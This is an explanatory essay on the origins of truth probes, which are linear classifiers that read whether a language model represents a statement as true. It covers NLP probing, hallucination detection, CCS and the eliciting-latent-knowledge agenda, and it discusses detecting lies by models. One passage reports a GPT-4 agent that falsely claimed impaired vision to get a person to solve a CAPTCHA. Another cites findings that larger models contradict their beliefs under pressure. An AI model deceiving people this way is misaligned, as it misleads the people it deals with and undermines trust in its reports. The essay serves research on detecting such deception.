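# The origins of truth probes in NLP probing, hallucination detection and the eliciting-latent-knowledge agenda

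## What a truth probe is, and what credit for it could mean

A truth probe is a small classifier that estimates whether a statement is true, using the numbers a language model such as GPT-4 or Llama computes internally as it processes text. The probe doesn't use the text the model produces, which is sometimes false. Researchers have built truth probes to detect invented facts, to steer models towards truthful answers and, more recently, to detect lies.

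Several groups arrived at the idea for different reasons. Since about 2015, researchers in language processing have trained small classifiers on neural networks to find out which grammatical facts the networks encode. Others wanted to detect hallucination, the fluent production of false information. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, a 2021 report posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to get a model to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. How much credit ELK deserves for today's lie detectors depends partly on the facts and partly on what one means by credit.

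### Activations and the recipe for a probe

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds to every token's vector using information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation, or hidden state.

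An activation in LLaMA3-8B, an open model from Meta, consists of 4,096 numbers. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, read the activation at layer 12 for the last token of each statement. They picked that layer because it separated true and false statements most, relative to the scatter within each group. They chose the last token based on an experiment by Marks and Tegmark (2023) in *The Geometry of Truth*. Marks and Tegmark ran a model on a true sentence placing Toronto in Canada, saved the activations, and pasted them one at a time into a run on a false sentence placing Chicago there. Replacing the activation at the end of the sentence was one of the replacements that moved the model's output towards "true". This makes sense because the model processes text from left to right, so only activations at the end can reflect the whole claim.

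*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general setup. A model *f* turns an input *x* into an activation *f_l(x)* at layer *l*, and a separate classifier *g* maps that activation to some property *z*. Training *g* does not change *f*. For a truth probe, the possible values of *z* are true and false, and the usual supervised recipe is as follows.

1. Collect statements and label each one true or false.
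2. Feed them to the model one at a time and save an activation **x** for each.
3. Fit a weight vector **w** and a number *b* so that *p* = σ(**w**·**x** + *b*) comes out near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones.
4. Test the result on statements about a topic that the training data left out.

Here **w**·**x** means multiplying each number in the activation by its weight and adding up the products. The sigmoid function σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)) maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far along it an activation lies. Fitting the probe means lowering a penalty of −log *p* for each true statement and −log(1 − *p*) for each false one.

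Suppose a model had activations of only two numbers. The values below are invented, and **w** = (2, −1) with *b* = −2.

| Statement | Label | Activation | **w**·**x** + *b* | *p* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokyo is in Japan | true | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Toronto is in Canada | true | (3, 2) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Hanoi is in Poland | false | (1, 2) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Chicago is in Canada | false | (2, 4) | −2 | 0.12 |
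| *Held out:* the Spanish word "uno" means "one" | true | (3, 3) | 1 | 0.73 |
| *Held out:* the giant anteater is a fish | false | (1, 1) | −1 | 0.27 |

Neither coordinate sorts the city sentences alone: the first is 2 for both Tokyo and Chicago, the second is 2 for both Toronto and Hanoi. The weighted sum does sort them. A true statement at 0.88 incurs a penalty of 0.13; at 0.12 it would incur 2.1, which is what drives the weights to where they are. (With points this easy to separate, a real fitting procedure would go on enlarging the weights until someone stopped it.)

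The held-out rows are meant to rule out a probe that has only learned facts about cities. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) trained a classifier called SAPLMA, a small neural network instead of the linear formula, on five topics and tested it on a sixth, rotating through all six. Testing on a new topic does not rule out every shortcut. Each true sentence among the six above pairs things that belong together, so a probe for "these two things go together" would score as well as a probe for truth. Adding the word "not" to the sentences would distinguish the two probes, which is partly why Marks and Tegmark trained on negated sentences.

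### Truth, belief and lying

The labels in step 1 describe the world, but people who use a truth probe often want to know whether the model represents the statement as true, or whether the model is lying.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a test of honesty in language models, distinguishes inaccuracy from lying by tracking the ground truth, the model's belief *B* and its statement *S*. A model is inaccurate when *B* is false. It lies when *S* differs from *B* and the aim is for the listener to accept *S*. The paper uses "belief", without any claim about an inner life, to mean the answer a model gives to factual questions when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided that answer stays consistent across related questions.

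If a model represents the Great Wall of China as built mainly for symbolic purposes and tells a user so, it makes an honest error, because the false statement matches its belief. By contrast, an agent based on GPT-4 lied in a case that OpenAI documented in 2023 and Marks and Tegmark retell. The agent needed a person's help with a CAPTCHA, the kind of puzzle websites use to keep software out, and claimed to be a human with impaired vision. It had written in its working notes, "I should make up an excuse for why I cannot solve CAPTCHAs."

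A detector of false statements should fire in both cases, but a lie detector should fire only on the claim about eyesight. A model can also lie by saying something true, as the Great Wall model may do if it is under pressure to please a client who prefers the defensive explanation, which contradicts the model's own belief.

| Case | Is the statement true? | Does the model represent it as true? | Is it a lie? |
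| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Great Wall, model reports its belief | no | yes | no |
| GPT-4 agent on its eyesight | no | no | yes |
| Great Wall, model contradicts its belief | yes | no | disputed |

Researchers disagree about whether the last row counts as a lie. Ren and colleagues say it does, as do Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), who define lying in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* as generating statements the model believes to be false. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, also require the statement to actually be false.

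Measured accuracy and honesty can also move in opposite directions. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Larger models tended to have more correct beliefs but to contradict them more often under pressure. A test of factual accuracy therefore cannot stand in for a test of honesty. The comparison does not show that size causes lying, because it mixes developers with different training methods.

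Of the three labels, belief is the hardest to obtain. Hopkins and colleagues asked each question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, and then had GPT-5 review the apparent contradictions with full information about the case. The review changed about a quarter of the labels. *Did you lie?*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute by Cooney, Africa and Irving, reports that models trained to lie as test subjects for lie detectors often do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. A detector that doesn't flag such a statement as a lie may therefore be correct.

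Early truth probes could largely avoid this difficulty. Marks and Tegmark chose simple statements whose truth or falsity their models were very likely to understand, so the label for a statement's truth nearly always matched the label for the model's belief. A high score on such data therefore doesn't show whether the probe has found truth or belief.

### ELK and the order of events

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report facts that it has in effect worked out but that people cannot see. In their running example, an AI guarding a diamond can predict that a camera will show the diamond safe because somebody has tampered with the camera. A solution would get the AI to answer "Is the diamond still there?" from its own representation of the world, even where a human watching the screen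 would be fooled.

ELK therefore belongs in the belief column of the table above. Christiano and colleagues say that the questions they care about concern the outside world, not whether the AI is "lying". A lie detector needs an answer to the ELK question, a comparison of that answer with what the model asserts, and some account of why the model asserts it.

The main dates are these:

- **2015.** Köhn, and Gupta and colleagues, train classifiers on word embeddings (fixed vectors, one per word) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Belinkov names these as perhaps the first probing studies.
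- **October 2016.** Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fit a linear classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks. They call the classifiers "probes" and compare them to thermometers.
- **December 2021.** ARC publishes the ELK report.
- **December 2022.** Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduce contrast-consistent search (CCS), a truth probe that needs no true/false labels.
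- **April 2023.** Azaria and Mitchell post SAPLMA, a supervised truth classifier meant for hallucinations.
- **June 2023.** Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, use probes to find truth directions and shift activations along them while the model writes (ITI).
- **2025.** Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues train probes for deception, the example that *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) cites for that line of work.

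Linear probes date from 2016, the ELK report from 2021, and CCS from 2022. This timing alone doesn't show that ELK led researchers to use probes to look for truth, because language models also changed over those years. Marks and Tegmark found that a linear representation of truth emerges as models grow, and that larger models have a more general one that applies across topics and sentence types. A truth probe tried in 2016 might have found no such representation.

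### Four kinds of credit

Credit for the **method** goes to whoever devised the way of reading activations, and the evidence for it is in the equations and their dates. Alain and Bengio wrote their probe as softmax(*W***h** + *b*), where **h** is the activation and softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. With two classes, this reduces to σ(**w**·**h** + *b*), where **w** is the difference between the two rows of *W*. Burns and colleagues use the same form in CCS but change the quantity that the fitting procedure minimises, so any claim of novelty for CCS has to rest on that change.

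Credit for the **problem** goes to whoever said what the classifier should find and why it mattered. The evidence for this is the purpose each paper states. Azaria and Mitchell are motivated by models that give wrong information in a confident tone. Burns and colleagues want to discover what a model knows rather than what it says. Marks and Tegmark cite the ELK report when they state their goal, a technique for determining whether a model believes a given statement. Stated purposes are weaker evidence than equations, because authors write introductions after they have results, and with readers in mind.

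Credit for the **tests** covers the datasets, controls and rival methods used to tell good probes from bad ones. Bürger and colleagues took four of the six topic datasets in *Truth is Universal* from Azaria and Mitchell and the other two from Marks and Tegmark, and they used CCS as one of their baselines. Marks and Tegmark also included 1,200 of Azaria and Mitchell's sentences about companies. Language research contributed controls such as retraining a probe on randomly assigned labels, which exposes probes that merely memorise. SAPLMA would therefore deserve considerable credit for the tests even if it deserved none for the method.

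Credit for **speed** depends on what would have come later, or not at all, without ELK. Work that started from the agenda is relevant, such as *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page by the open research group EleutherAI that begins from ARC's statement of the problem. Similar work by people with other motives matters at least as much, because it limits how much later the idea could have appeared without ELK. If ELK deserves all the credit for CCS, and SAPLMA would have appeared in April 2023 regardless, then a working truth classifier was at most about four months away when CCS came out, and ELK brought the bare idea forward by no more than that. This limit doesn't hold if SAPLMA depended on CCS.

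We cannot decide between those two suppositions from reference lists. Azaria and Mitchell cite CCS but set it aside because it needs two versions of each prompt and training data from the same topic as the test, which they consider impractical for checking text as a model writes it. The citation shows that they knew of CCS, but it is little evidence that their work descends from it. It also does not show when they learned of CCS, since they revised the paper in October 2023 and the published version came out that December. Li and colleagues are a harder case because they call the probe a standard tool, citing Alain and Bengio, and also say that they follow CCS in eliciting latent knowledge from activations. A citation count would credit both sources equally, without showing whether the paper would exist if either had been missing.

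A missing citation is also hard to interpret. Researchers stop citing techniques once everybody uses them, and they pick up problems from talks, colleagues and online forums that they don't cite. Dated drafts and the researchers' own accounts of why they started would help.

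## Four answers to how much ELK deserves

Burns (2022) explained his reasons in *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, published the same month as CCS. He called his problem similar to ELK in many ways and was more or less happy with the ELK report's definition of honesty, but he expected a solution because of observations from outside ELK. Linear probes were already the standard way to evaluate image-recognition networks that had learned without labels, and in word embeddings, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". Burns thought alignment researchers underrated such observations.

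By this account, ELK resembles the problem Burns worked on, and the intuitions behind his method came from research on representations. People who accept both points could still say that ELK deserves a lot of credit, that it deserves little, that several groups would have found truth probes anyway, or that there is nothing yet to take credit for. Named authors hold parts of these positions, and the rest is reconstructed from how researchers describe the origins of their work.

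### ELK deserves much

1. Lie detection depends on the gap between what a model says and what it represents as true.
2. The ELK report turned that gap into a research problem and explained why human labels cannot close it on questions that people cannot answer.
3. CCS was the first experimental attempt at the problem, in a milder form, on real language models.
4. Much of the later work on truth probes extended CCS or criticised it.
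5. Therefore, without ELK, lie detectors would have come later or had a different target.

A defender of this argument can concede that ELK contributed no equation, and even that CCS works poorly, because a flawed method still matters if it prompts others to find better ones.

The nearest thing to a published defence is a January 2024 review posted under Burns's essay on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. The reviewer described CCS as a variant of ELK that researchers can study by experiment in the average case. ARC, by contrast, wanted a method that would work in the worst case, however alien a model's way of representing the world. The reviewer gave Burns significant credit for pioneering the direction when others were sceptical, and listed two forum posts and four papers that discuss or build on CCS, including *The Geometry of Truth*. An early version of the review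 said that the paper introduced the idea of unsupervised knowledge discovery, but after some readers objected, the reviewer changed this to say that the paper boosted the idea.

Others have described how many people ELK and CCS attracted. The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals for solving ELK in early 2022 and awarded $274,000 for the best of them. One participant recalls weekend retreats on the problem and guesses that at least 100 people engaged with it, quite plausibly more than 500. A forum moderator, responding to a critical post about CCS by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, knew of dozens of people who had wanted to start research in that direction. Another forum member guessed that CCS spread so widely because the ELK report was still new and exciting, interpretability was in fashion, and CCS put truth into mathematical form. Only the first of these reasons is about ELK.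 These accounts are all about attention, and they support credit for speed only if the people involved would otherwise have worked on something else.

Some authors also place themselves in this line. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) begins its related work with ELK, before truth probes, and suggests that probes may be a promising approach to it. The LessWrong tag page for ELK lists a 2025 post about uses for deception probes among the theoretical discussions of 2022.

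### ELK deserves little

1. A truth probe is an ordinary probe with true/false labels, and researchers had trained ordinary probes for years before the ELK report.
2. Models that confidently invent facts gave people reason enough to try those labels. Nobody had to imagine an AI that knows more than its overseers.
3. The distinctive contribution of the ELK line was a way to do without labels, and the detectors that worked use labels.
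4. Therefore, today's detectors would look much the same if nobody had written the ELK report.

This argument is a reconstruction. Its clearest basis is the related-work section of *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), which leaves ELK out of the history. The section goes from classifiers that predict linguistic properties to SAPLMA, and then to research on linear truth directions. It lists CCS among the works "subsequent" to SAPLMA, although CCS came out four months earlier. This is probably because the paper cites the 2023 conference version of CCS, so the order is little evidence about influence.

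The premise about labels has support from alignment researchers. Farquhar and colleagues had hoped to build a deception detector by comparing what CCS recovered with what a model claimed. After much experimenting, they were more than 95% confident that CCS would not directly help alignment. In a later edit to their post, they called supervised methods such as SAPLMA "a good place to start" in many average cases. But they don't accept the conclusion, because they still think avoiding supervision is especially important in the bad cases ELK is about.

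A defender could add that ARC itself came to see a theoretical problem, formalising the presumption of independence, as central to its approach to ELK. That problem is quite different from training classifiers on activations.

The case for giving ELK little credit depends mostly on the premise about invented facts. A technique can go unused for years if nobody asks the question it could answer, so the case holds only if hallucination researchers asked that question independently.

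### The lines converged

This answer focuses on the models, since weaker ones may have had no consistent truth direction to find. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

Searching for truth probes was easy once a capable model was available, and by 2022 several groups had their own reasons to try. CCS, SAPLMA and ITI appeared within about six months of each other. This suggests that somebody would have found them around then even if any one of these lines of research had been missing.

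If convergence is the right answer, neither ELK nor hallucination research deserves special credit, and much of the credit for speed belongs to the people who built and released large models.

This position is also a reconstruction, based on papers that present the methods together. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) names CCS, ITI and SAPLMA in one sentence as early work on truth directions, and cites Alain and Bengio for probing itself. The forum report *How well do truth probes generalise?* pools eight probing algorithms from four papers and sorts them by whether they use labels and whether they use grouped data, without regard to their origins.

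However, methods can also resemble each other because they derive from the same earlier work. To have converged, the groups must have worked largely independently, and Li and colleagues say that they follow CCS, which makes their method hard to count as an example of convergence.

### The question is premature

One answer is that nobody can take credit for a lie detector yet, because none exists. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) argue in *Still no lie detector for language models* that SAPLMA and CCS fail to generalise in very basic ways. They also make a conceptual objection, that these methods are unlikely to measure a model's beliefs even if it has some. Better training data might answer the experimental objection but would not answer the conceptual one. Their conclusion is only about the detectors, and the argument about credit is reconstructed from it.

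People sympathetic to ELK have said similar things. Burns listed several things he thought the CCS paper did not show, including that the method can detect lies by an actively deceptive model. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, thought that the direction was promising but that people "got a bit carried away" with the results. EleutherAI, whose researchers cite ELK as the motive for their follow-up to CCS, described that project's experiments as largely unsuccessful.

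How widely this answer applies depends on which lies a detector needs to catch. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements performed close to chance (AUROC about 0.55) on lies in which a model changes its answer to match the user's opinion. A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying in their study together did well on every kind. That could count as a working detector for someone who only needs to catch familiar kinds of lies, but not for someone worried about a model that lies in a new way.

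The argument bears least on credit for the problem, because people can pose a problem well and leave it unsolved.

### Where the answers part

The arguments for giving ELK much credit and for giving it little conflict less than they seem to. Both sides can accept that the method came from language research and that the ELK report stated its problem well. They disagree mainly about whether ELK sped up the work and whether its statement of the problem influenced today's detectors. Answering five factual questions would help decide between the four answers.

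- **Whether the method existed before ELK.** Linear probes did, so what remains open is whether anybody had aimed one at the truth of whole statements. An example from before December 2021 would favour little credit. Attempts that failed because the models were too small would favour convergence. If suitable models existed and nobody had tried, ELK's question looks more valuable. CCS might also claim novelty for its own procedure. The reviewer of Burns's essay thought that the contrast pairs drove its performance, more than the new training objective did, so that claim would have to rest on the pairs.

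- **Whether hallucination research reached truth probes unaided.** Drafts or code for SAPLMA from before CCS came out would favour little credit. So would a similar detector by hallucination researchers who had not seen CCS. If groups with other motives had also got there independently, convergence would explain more. Evidence that Azaria and Mitchell began because of CCS would favour much credit.

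- **What ELK added.** The candidates are the question itself, the people and money it attracted, harder tests, and the aim of doing without labels. If later detectors depend on any of these, ELK deserves more. If only the last was new and detector builders dropped it, ELK deserves little for the detectors. The aim did survive CCS: Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, with Burns as a co-author, present an algorithm for drawing out a model's skills that competes with training on human labels. ELK may also have supplied the standard that existing probes fail. In that case people who call the question premature would themselves be relying on it.

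- **Whether truthfulness interventions arose separately.** Suppose the researchers behind ITI and similar methods were already steering models for other purposes and then turned to truth. That would favour convergence. If they took the target from CCS, much credit becomes more plausible. Interventions that need only directions from ordinary labelled probes would give language research more of the credit for the method, whoever suggested the target.

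- **What today's lie detectors use.** Plain classifiers trained on labelled examples would favour little credit, at least for the method. Contrast pairs, or tests on questions that the people labelling the data could not answer, would favour much. A mixture of parts from every line would fit convergence, but it would also fit a history in which one line came first and the others borrowed from it. If detectors miss the kinds of lie that their training data left out, the question is premature whatever they use.

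## Whether the method already existed: probing classifiers in language research

Probing was at least six years old when ARC published the ELK report, so the report did not invent the method. It is less clear how close anyone had come to applying it to truth, or whether the people who later did so learned it from language research.

### Several inventions of one method

An early form of the method dates from 2011, when Montavon and colleagues compressed the features at each layer of small image-recognition networks and measured how well a linear classifier performed on the compressed features. Alain and Bengio say this work had a starting point similar to their own. Belinkov writes that Gupta's group and Köhn probed word embeddings in 2015 because they wanted a more detailed evaluation than they could get by measuring the performance of a larger system that used the embeddings.

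Three more groups followed in 2016. Shi, Padhi and Knight studied how much grammar a translation system learns without having any built in, by predicting properties such as tense from its hidden states. Adi and colleagues used the single vector that a network produces for a whole sentence to predict the sentence's length, its words and their order. Ettinger and colleagues looked for semantic information in such vectors. Adi's group used the term "auxiliary prediction tasks", others used "diagnostic classifiers", and Alain and Bengio, working on images that same year, used "probes". The different terms suggest that the groups were not simply copying one another.

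Alain and Bengio's best-known experiment used ResNet-50, a network trained to name the object in a photograph. They attached a linear classifier after each of its 16 blocks of layers and trained each classifier on the same task. The classifiers' error rate on new photographs was 94% after the first block, 77% after the eighth, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. Since a later layer cannot contain information about the photograph that the earlier layers lacked, the falling error shows that the network rearranges its information into a form a linear classifier can use.

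They also pointed out that researchers can train a probe on labels other than those for the network's own task, to ask, "Is there any information about factor ___ present in this part of the model?" In a truth probe, the factor is whether a statement is true.

Language researchers used probes to look for grammar and simple aspects of meaning. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, standardised the practice with ten properties, each with 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences taken from books. They trained three kinds of sentence encoder (networks that turn a sentence into one vector) on tasks such as translation, then probed them. For tense, they made sure that no main verb form in the test sentences appeared in the probe's training sentences, so the probe could not succeed by remembering that "walked" is past.

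The table gives their accuracies in percent for five properties with two possible answers, where guessing scores 50. The word-count column shows results for a Naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from individual words and ignores their order. The last two columns show results for an encoder that reads the sentence in both directions, before and after training to translate English into German.

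| Property | Word counts | Average of word embeddings | Untrained encoder | Trained encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the main verb past or present? | 77.7 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 90.5 |
| Is the subject singular or plural? | 68.9 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.9 |
| Has somebody swapped two neighbouring words? | 49.5 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 72.1 |
| Has somebody replaced a noun or verb with an odd one? | 38.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.4 |
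| Has somebody reversed two clauses? | 50.5 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 76.2 |

The 90.5% accuracy on tense is less impressive next to the other results in the same row. Word counts alone reach 77.7%, because other verbs in a sentence tend to share the main verb's tense. In 95% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common one. An encoder with random weights, using ready-made word embeddings, comes within 1.3 points of the trained encoder.

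A year later, Hewitt and Manning (2019) probed for a sentence's whole grammatical tree rather than a single label. In *A structural probe for finding syntax in word representations*, they looked for a linear transformation of a model's word vectors that makes the squared distance between two words match the number of steps between them in the tree.

### What a probing score depends on

Belinkov's notation makes it easier to see what these comparisons are for. Besides the model *f* and the probe *g*, which maps the activation *f_l(x)* to a property *z*, it includes two datasets. Developers trained the model on *D*<sub>O</sub>, and the researcher trains and tests the probe on *D*<sub>P</sub>. The result is a score that depends on all four:

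PERF(*g*, *f*, *D*<sub>O</sub>, *D*<sub>P</sub>)

For a truth probe, *f* is a language model, *D*<sub>O</sub> is the text it learned from, and *D*<sub>P</sub> is a collection of statements labeled true or false. People usually report the probe's score as a fact about *f* ("the model represents truth"), but a different probe or set of statements could change the score.

Belinkov asks how to interpret a probe's score of 87.8. Researchers have compared such scores with those from always guessing the most common label, from simpler features such as word embeddings, and from untrained copies of the model. For an upper limit, they have used human performance or a model trained specifically for the property. Alain and Bengio had seen early on why the untrained copy matters, when a probe's error fell from 8% to 2% as they moved it deeper into a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten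 digits.

Belinkov also criticizes the vocabulary researchers used. They took a good probe score as a sign of the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of information, often without defining the word. Some also took it as a sign of how the model performs its task.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

A powerful enough probe with enough examples could learn a task that the model has learned nothing about. A large probe trained on thousands of sentences about cities might learn geography from the labels, using the activations only to tell which city each sentence names.

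Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag. If "dog" drew "preposition", then every "dog" in the training and test data counted as a preposition. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

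In a made-up example, a large probe gets 97% of the real tags right and 93% of the random ones, while a linear probe gets 95% and 70%. The large probe's selectivity is 97 − 93 = 4 points, and the linear probe's is 95 − 70 = 25 points. The large probe is more accurate, but it does almost as well on random tags, which it can only memorise, so its 97% is weak evidence about the model. The linear probe is worse at memorising, so its 95% is better evidence that the model's vectors already separate nouns from verbs.

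Hewitt and Liang's actual results were similar:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The most popular way to restrain a probe was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of it during training, but this did not reliably improve selectivity. Measuring selectivity could also reverse a conclusion about the model. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can recognise individual words more easily from the first layer.

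Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need controls but objected that the random control task does not resemble language. A word like "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control task gives it the same tag everywhere, so the best model for the task only memorises each word's tag. They preferred to compare the information about *z* in the activation with the information left after applying some function to the activation. According to Belinkov, later work found the two criteria almost equivalent.

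*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case in which selectivity, the gap between a probe's scores on real and random tags, was misleading. A probe that worked by prompting the language model scored 74% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison. Other tests in the same paper had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to Hewitt and Liang's assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags.

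Control tasks must be adapted before they can be applied to truth, because Hewitt and Liang built them for words, and Belinkov finds it less clear how to build them for sentences. If every statement occurs once and receives a random label, no probe of any size can predict the labels of held-out statements. Control accuracy will be near 50%, so selectivity adds no information beyond ordinary accuracy. A more useful control would assign one random label to each recurring item, such as a city in a set of geography sentences.

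*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does something similar with probes that predict another property, whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when researchers paste it into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives each position a random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on shuffled labels by an average of 0.284 AUROC in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect more than position.

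### Measuring effort instead of accuracy

Selectivity depends on the size of the probe, which researchers had to adjust by hand. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) instead measured how hard it is to get from activations to labels, using the number of bits needed to encode the labels given the activations.

In a hypothetical example, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to him in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe, sending a label takes −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the probe gives that label. A label given probability 0.88 takes about 0.18 bits, and one given 0.12 takes about 3.1. If the probe gives true and false 0.5 each, every label takes exactly 1 bit.

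Bob doesn't have the trained probe, however, so the cost has to include it. One of Voita and Titov's two methods, the online code, does this indirectly:

1. Alice sends a small first block of labels at the full price.
2. She and Bob train identical probes on that block.
3. She uses the probe to send the next block more cheaply.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

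The total is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels in block *i* + 1),

where *t*₁ is the number of labels in the first block, *K* is the number of possible labels, and *p*ᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first *i* blocks. If a few examples reveal the pattern, later blocks are cheap and the total is small. If the probe has to memorise, it goes on making expensive mistakes for longer.

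Voita and Titov reran the part-of-speech experiment. On ELMo's word-embedding layer, a large probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). The code was shorter for the real tags, as it should be, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe settings for that layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

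They also compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights above the embeddings. A probe for parts of speech scored 97.8% on the first layer of the trained model and 95.7% on the same layer of the random one. The code lengths differed much more, at 192 kilobits for the trained model and 294 for the random one. A truth probe's accuracy could also understate the difference between a trained model and a random one.

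### What a probe can read and what the model uses

None of these measures shows that the model uses what the probe reads. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties that don't help with their task. They trained sentence encoders on natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the training data, they kept only pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help with the task.

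Probes could still read tense from the resulting vectors. On one encoder, they reached 82.8% accuracy after it was trained only on past-tense sentences and 82.9% after it was trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word embeddings that the encoders started with. When the same encoder was trained on the full data, starting from random embeddings cut probing accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%, still above chance. Using artificial data, Ravichander and colleagues found that networks encoded some properties well above chance even when those properties were random noise with respect to the task.

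Researchers edited activations with a probe's help to test whether models use the information probes find, and got mixed results. How much this matters for a truth probe depends on the claim being made. A probe could work as a lie detector even if the information it detected had no effect on what the model says, as long as it stayed accurate on new kinds of text. But it would then be poor evidence that the model has beliefs and acts on them.

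### How near the field came to truth

In one of the first probing studies, Gupta and colleagues predicted factual attributes of countries and cities, such as population, from the embeddings of their names. Their classifiers did not predict whether a sentence about a place was true.

Other researchers studied factual knowledge through a model's output. Petroni and colleagues (2019) gave language models factual sentences with a missing word and checked whether the models filled it in correctly. This method tests only the output, so it cannot detect when that output differs from what the model represents internally.

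In February 2022, *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) summarised the targets of probing classifiers as syntax, semantics, discourse and commonsense reasoning, without mentioning truth. This is only a sentence in an introduction, so it can't prove that nobody had tried to probe for truth, but truth was evidently not a usual target two months after the ELK report.

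Some of the usual probing targets were fairly close to truth. Conneau and colleagues' test for an odd noun or verb requires judging whether a whole sentence makes sense, which often depends on knowledge of the world. The probe scored 73.4% on the encoder trained to translate and 73.3% on the untrained one, so the training had added almost nothing. Natural language inference uses the labels true, false and undecided, but they apply to one sentence relative to another. Ravichander and colleagues worked with networks trained to make these judgements, but probed them for tense and number.

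Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) came closest to this method in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*. They gave the language models BART and T5 short texts in which the situation keeps changing, for example as someone pours coloured liquids from one beaker into another. Their probe took the activation for an object and a proposition about it, such as that a beaker is empty, and classified the proposition as true, false or undetermined. It recovered much of the current situation, including changes the text described only indirectly.

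This probe uses truth as its label, but only truth within a story. If the text says that somebody emptied the beaker, then the beaker is empty, and the text cannot be wrong. Given "Chicago is in Canada", a truth probe instead has to find a sign that the sentence conflicts with what the model learned in training.

In November 2021, a month before the ELK report, Hase and colleagues released *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, which was closer to truth probing in subject than in method. They used models' answers to judge whether the models have beliefs, for instance by checking whether the answers stayed the same when the input was rephrased, and they studied how to change those beliefs. They did not train a classifier to read beliefs from activations and compare its output with the models' answers.

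Before 2022, researchers had probes for facts about named things, probes for truth within a text, and behavioural tests for belief. I know of no probe from that time that combined these by reading from a model's activations whether a statement about the real world was true.

 Belinkov's 2021 review does not mention one either.

Anybody could have fitted a linear probe for truth before the ELK report, using existing models and labeled claims. Google had released T5 in 2019 and EleutherAI released GPT-J in mid-2021, and Burns and colleagues later used both for CCS. Researchers had been training fact-checking systems on claims labeled for factual correctness since at least 2018. But language researchers probably had no reason to compare a model's internal representation of a claim with its answer, since they mostly used probes to find out what networks had learned.

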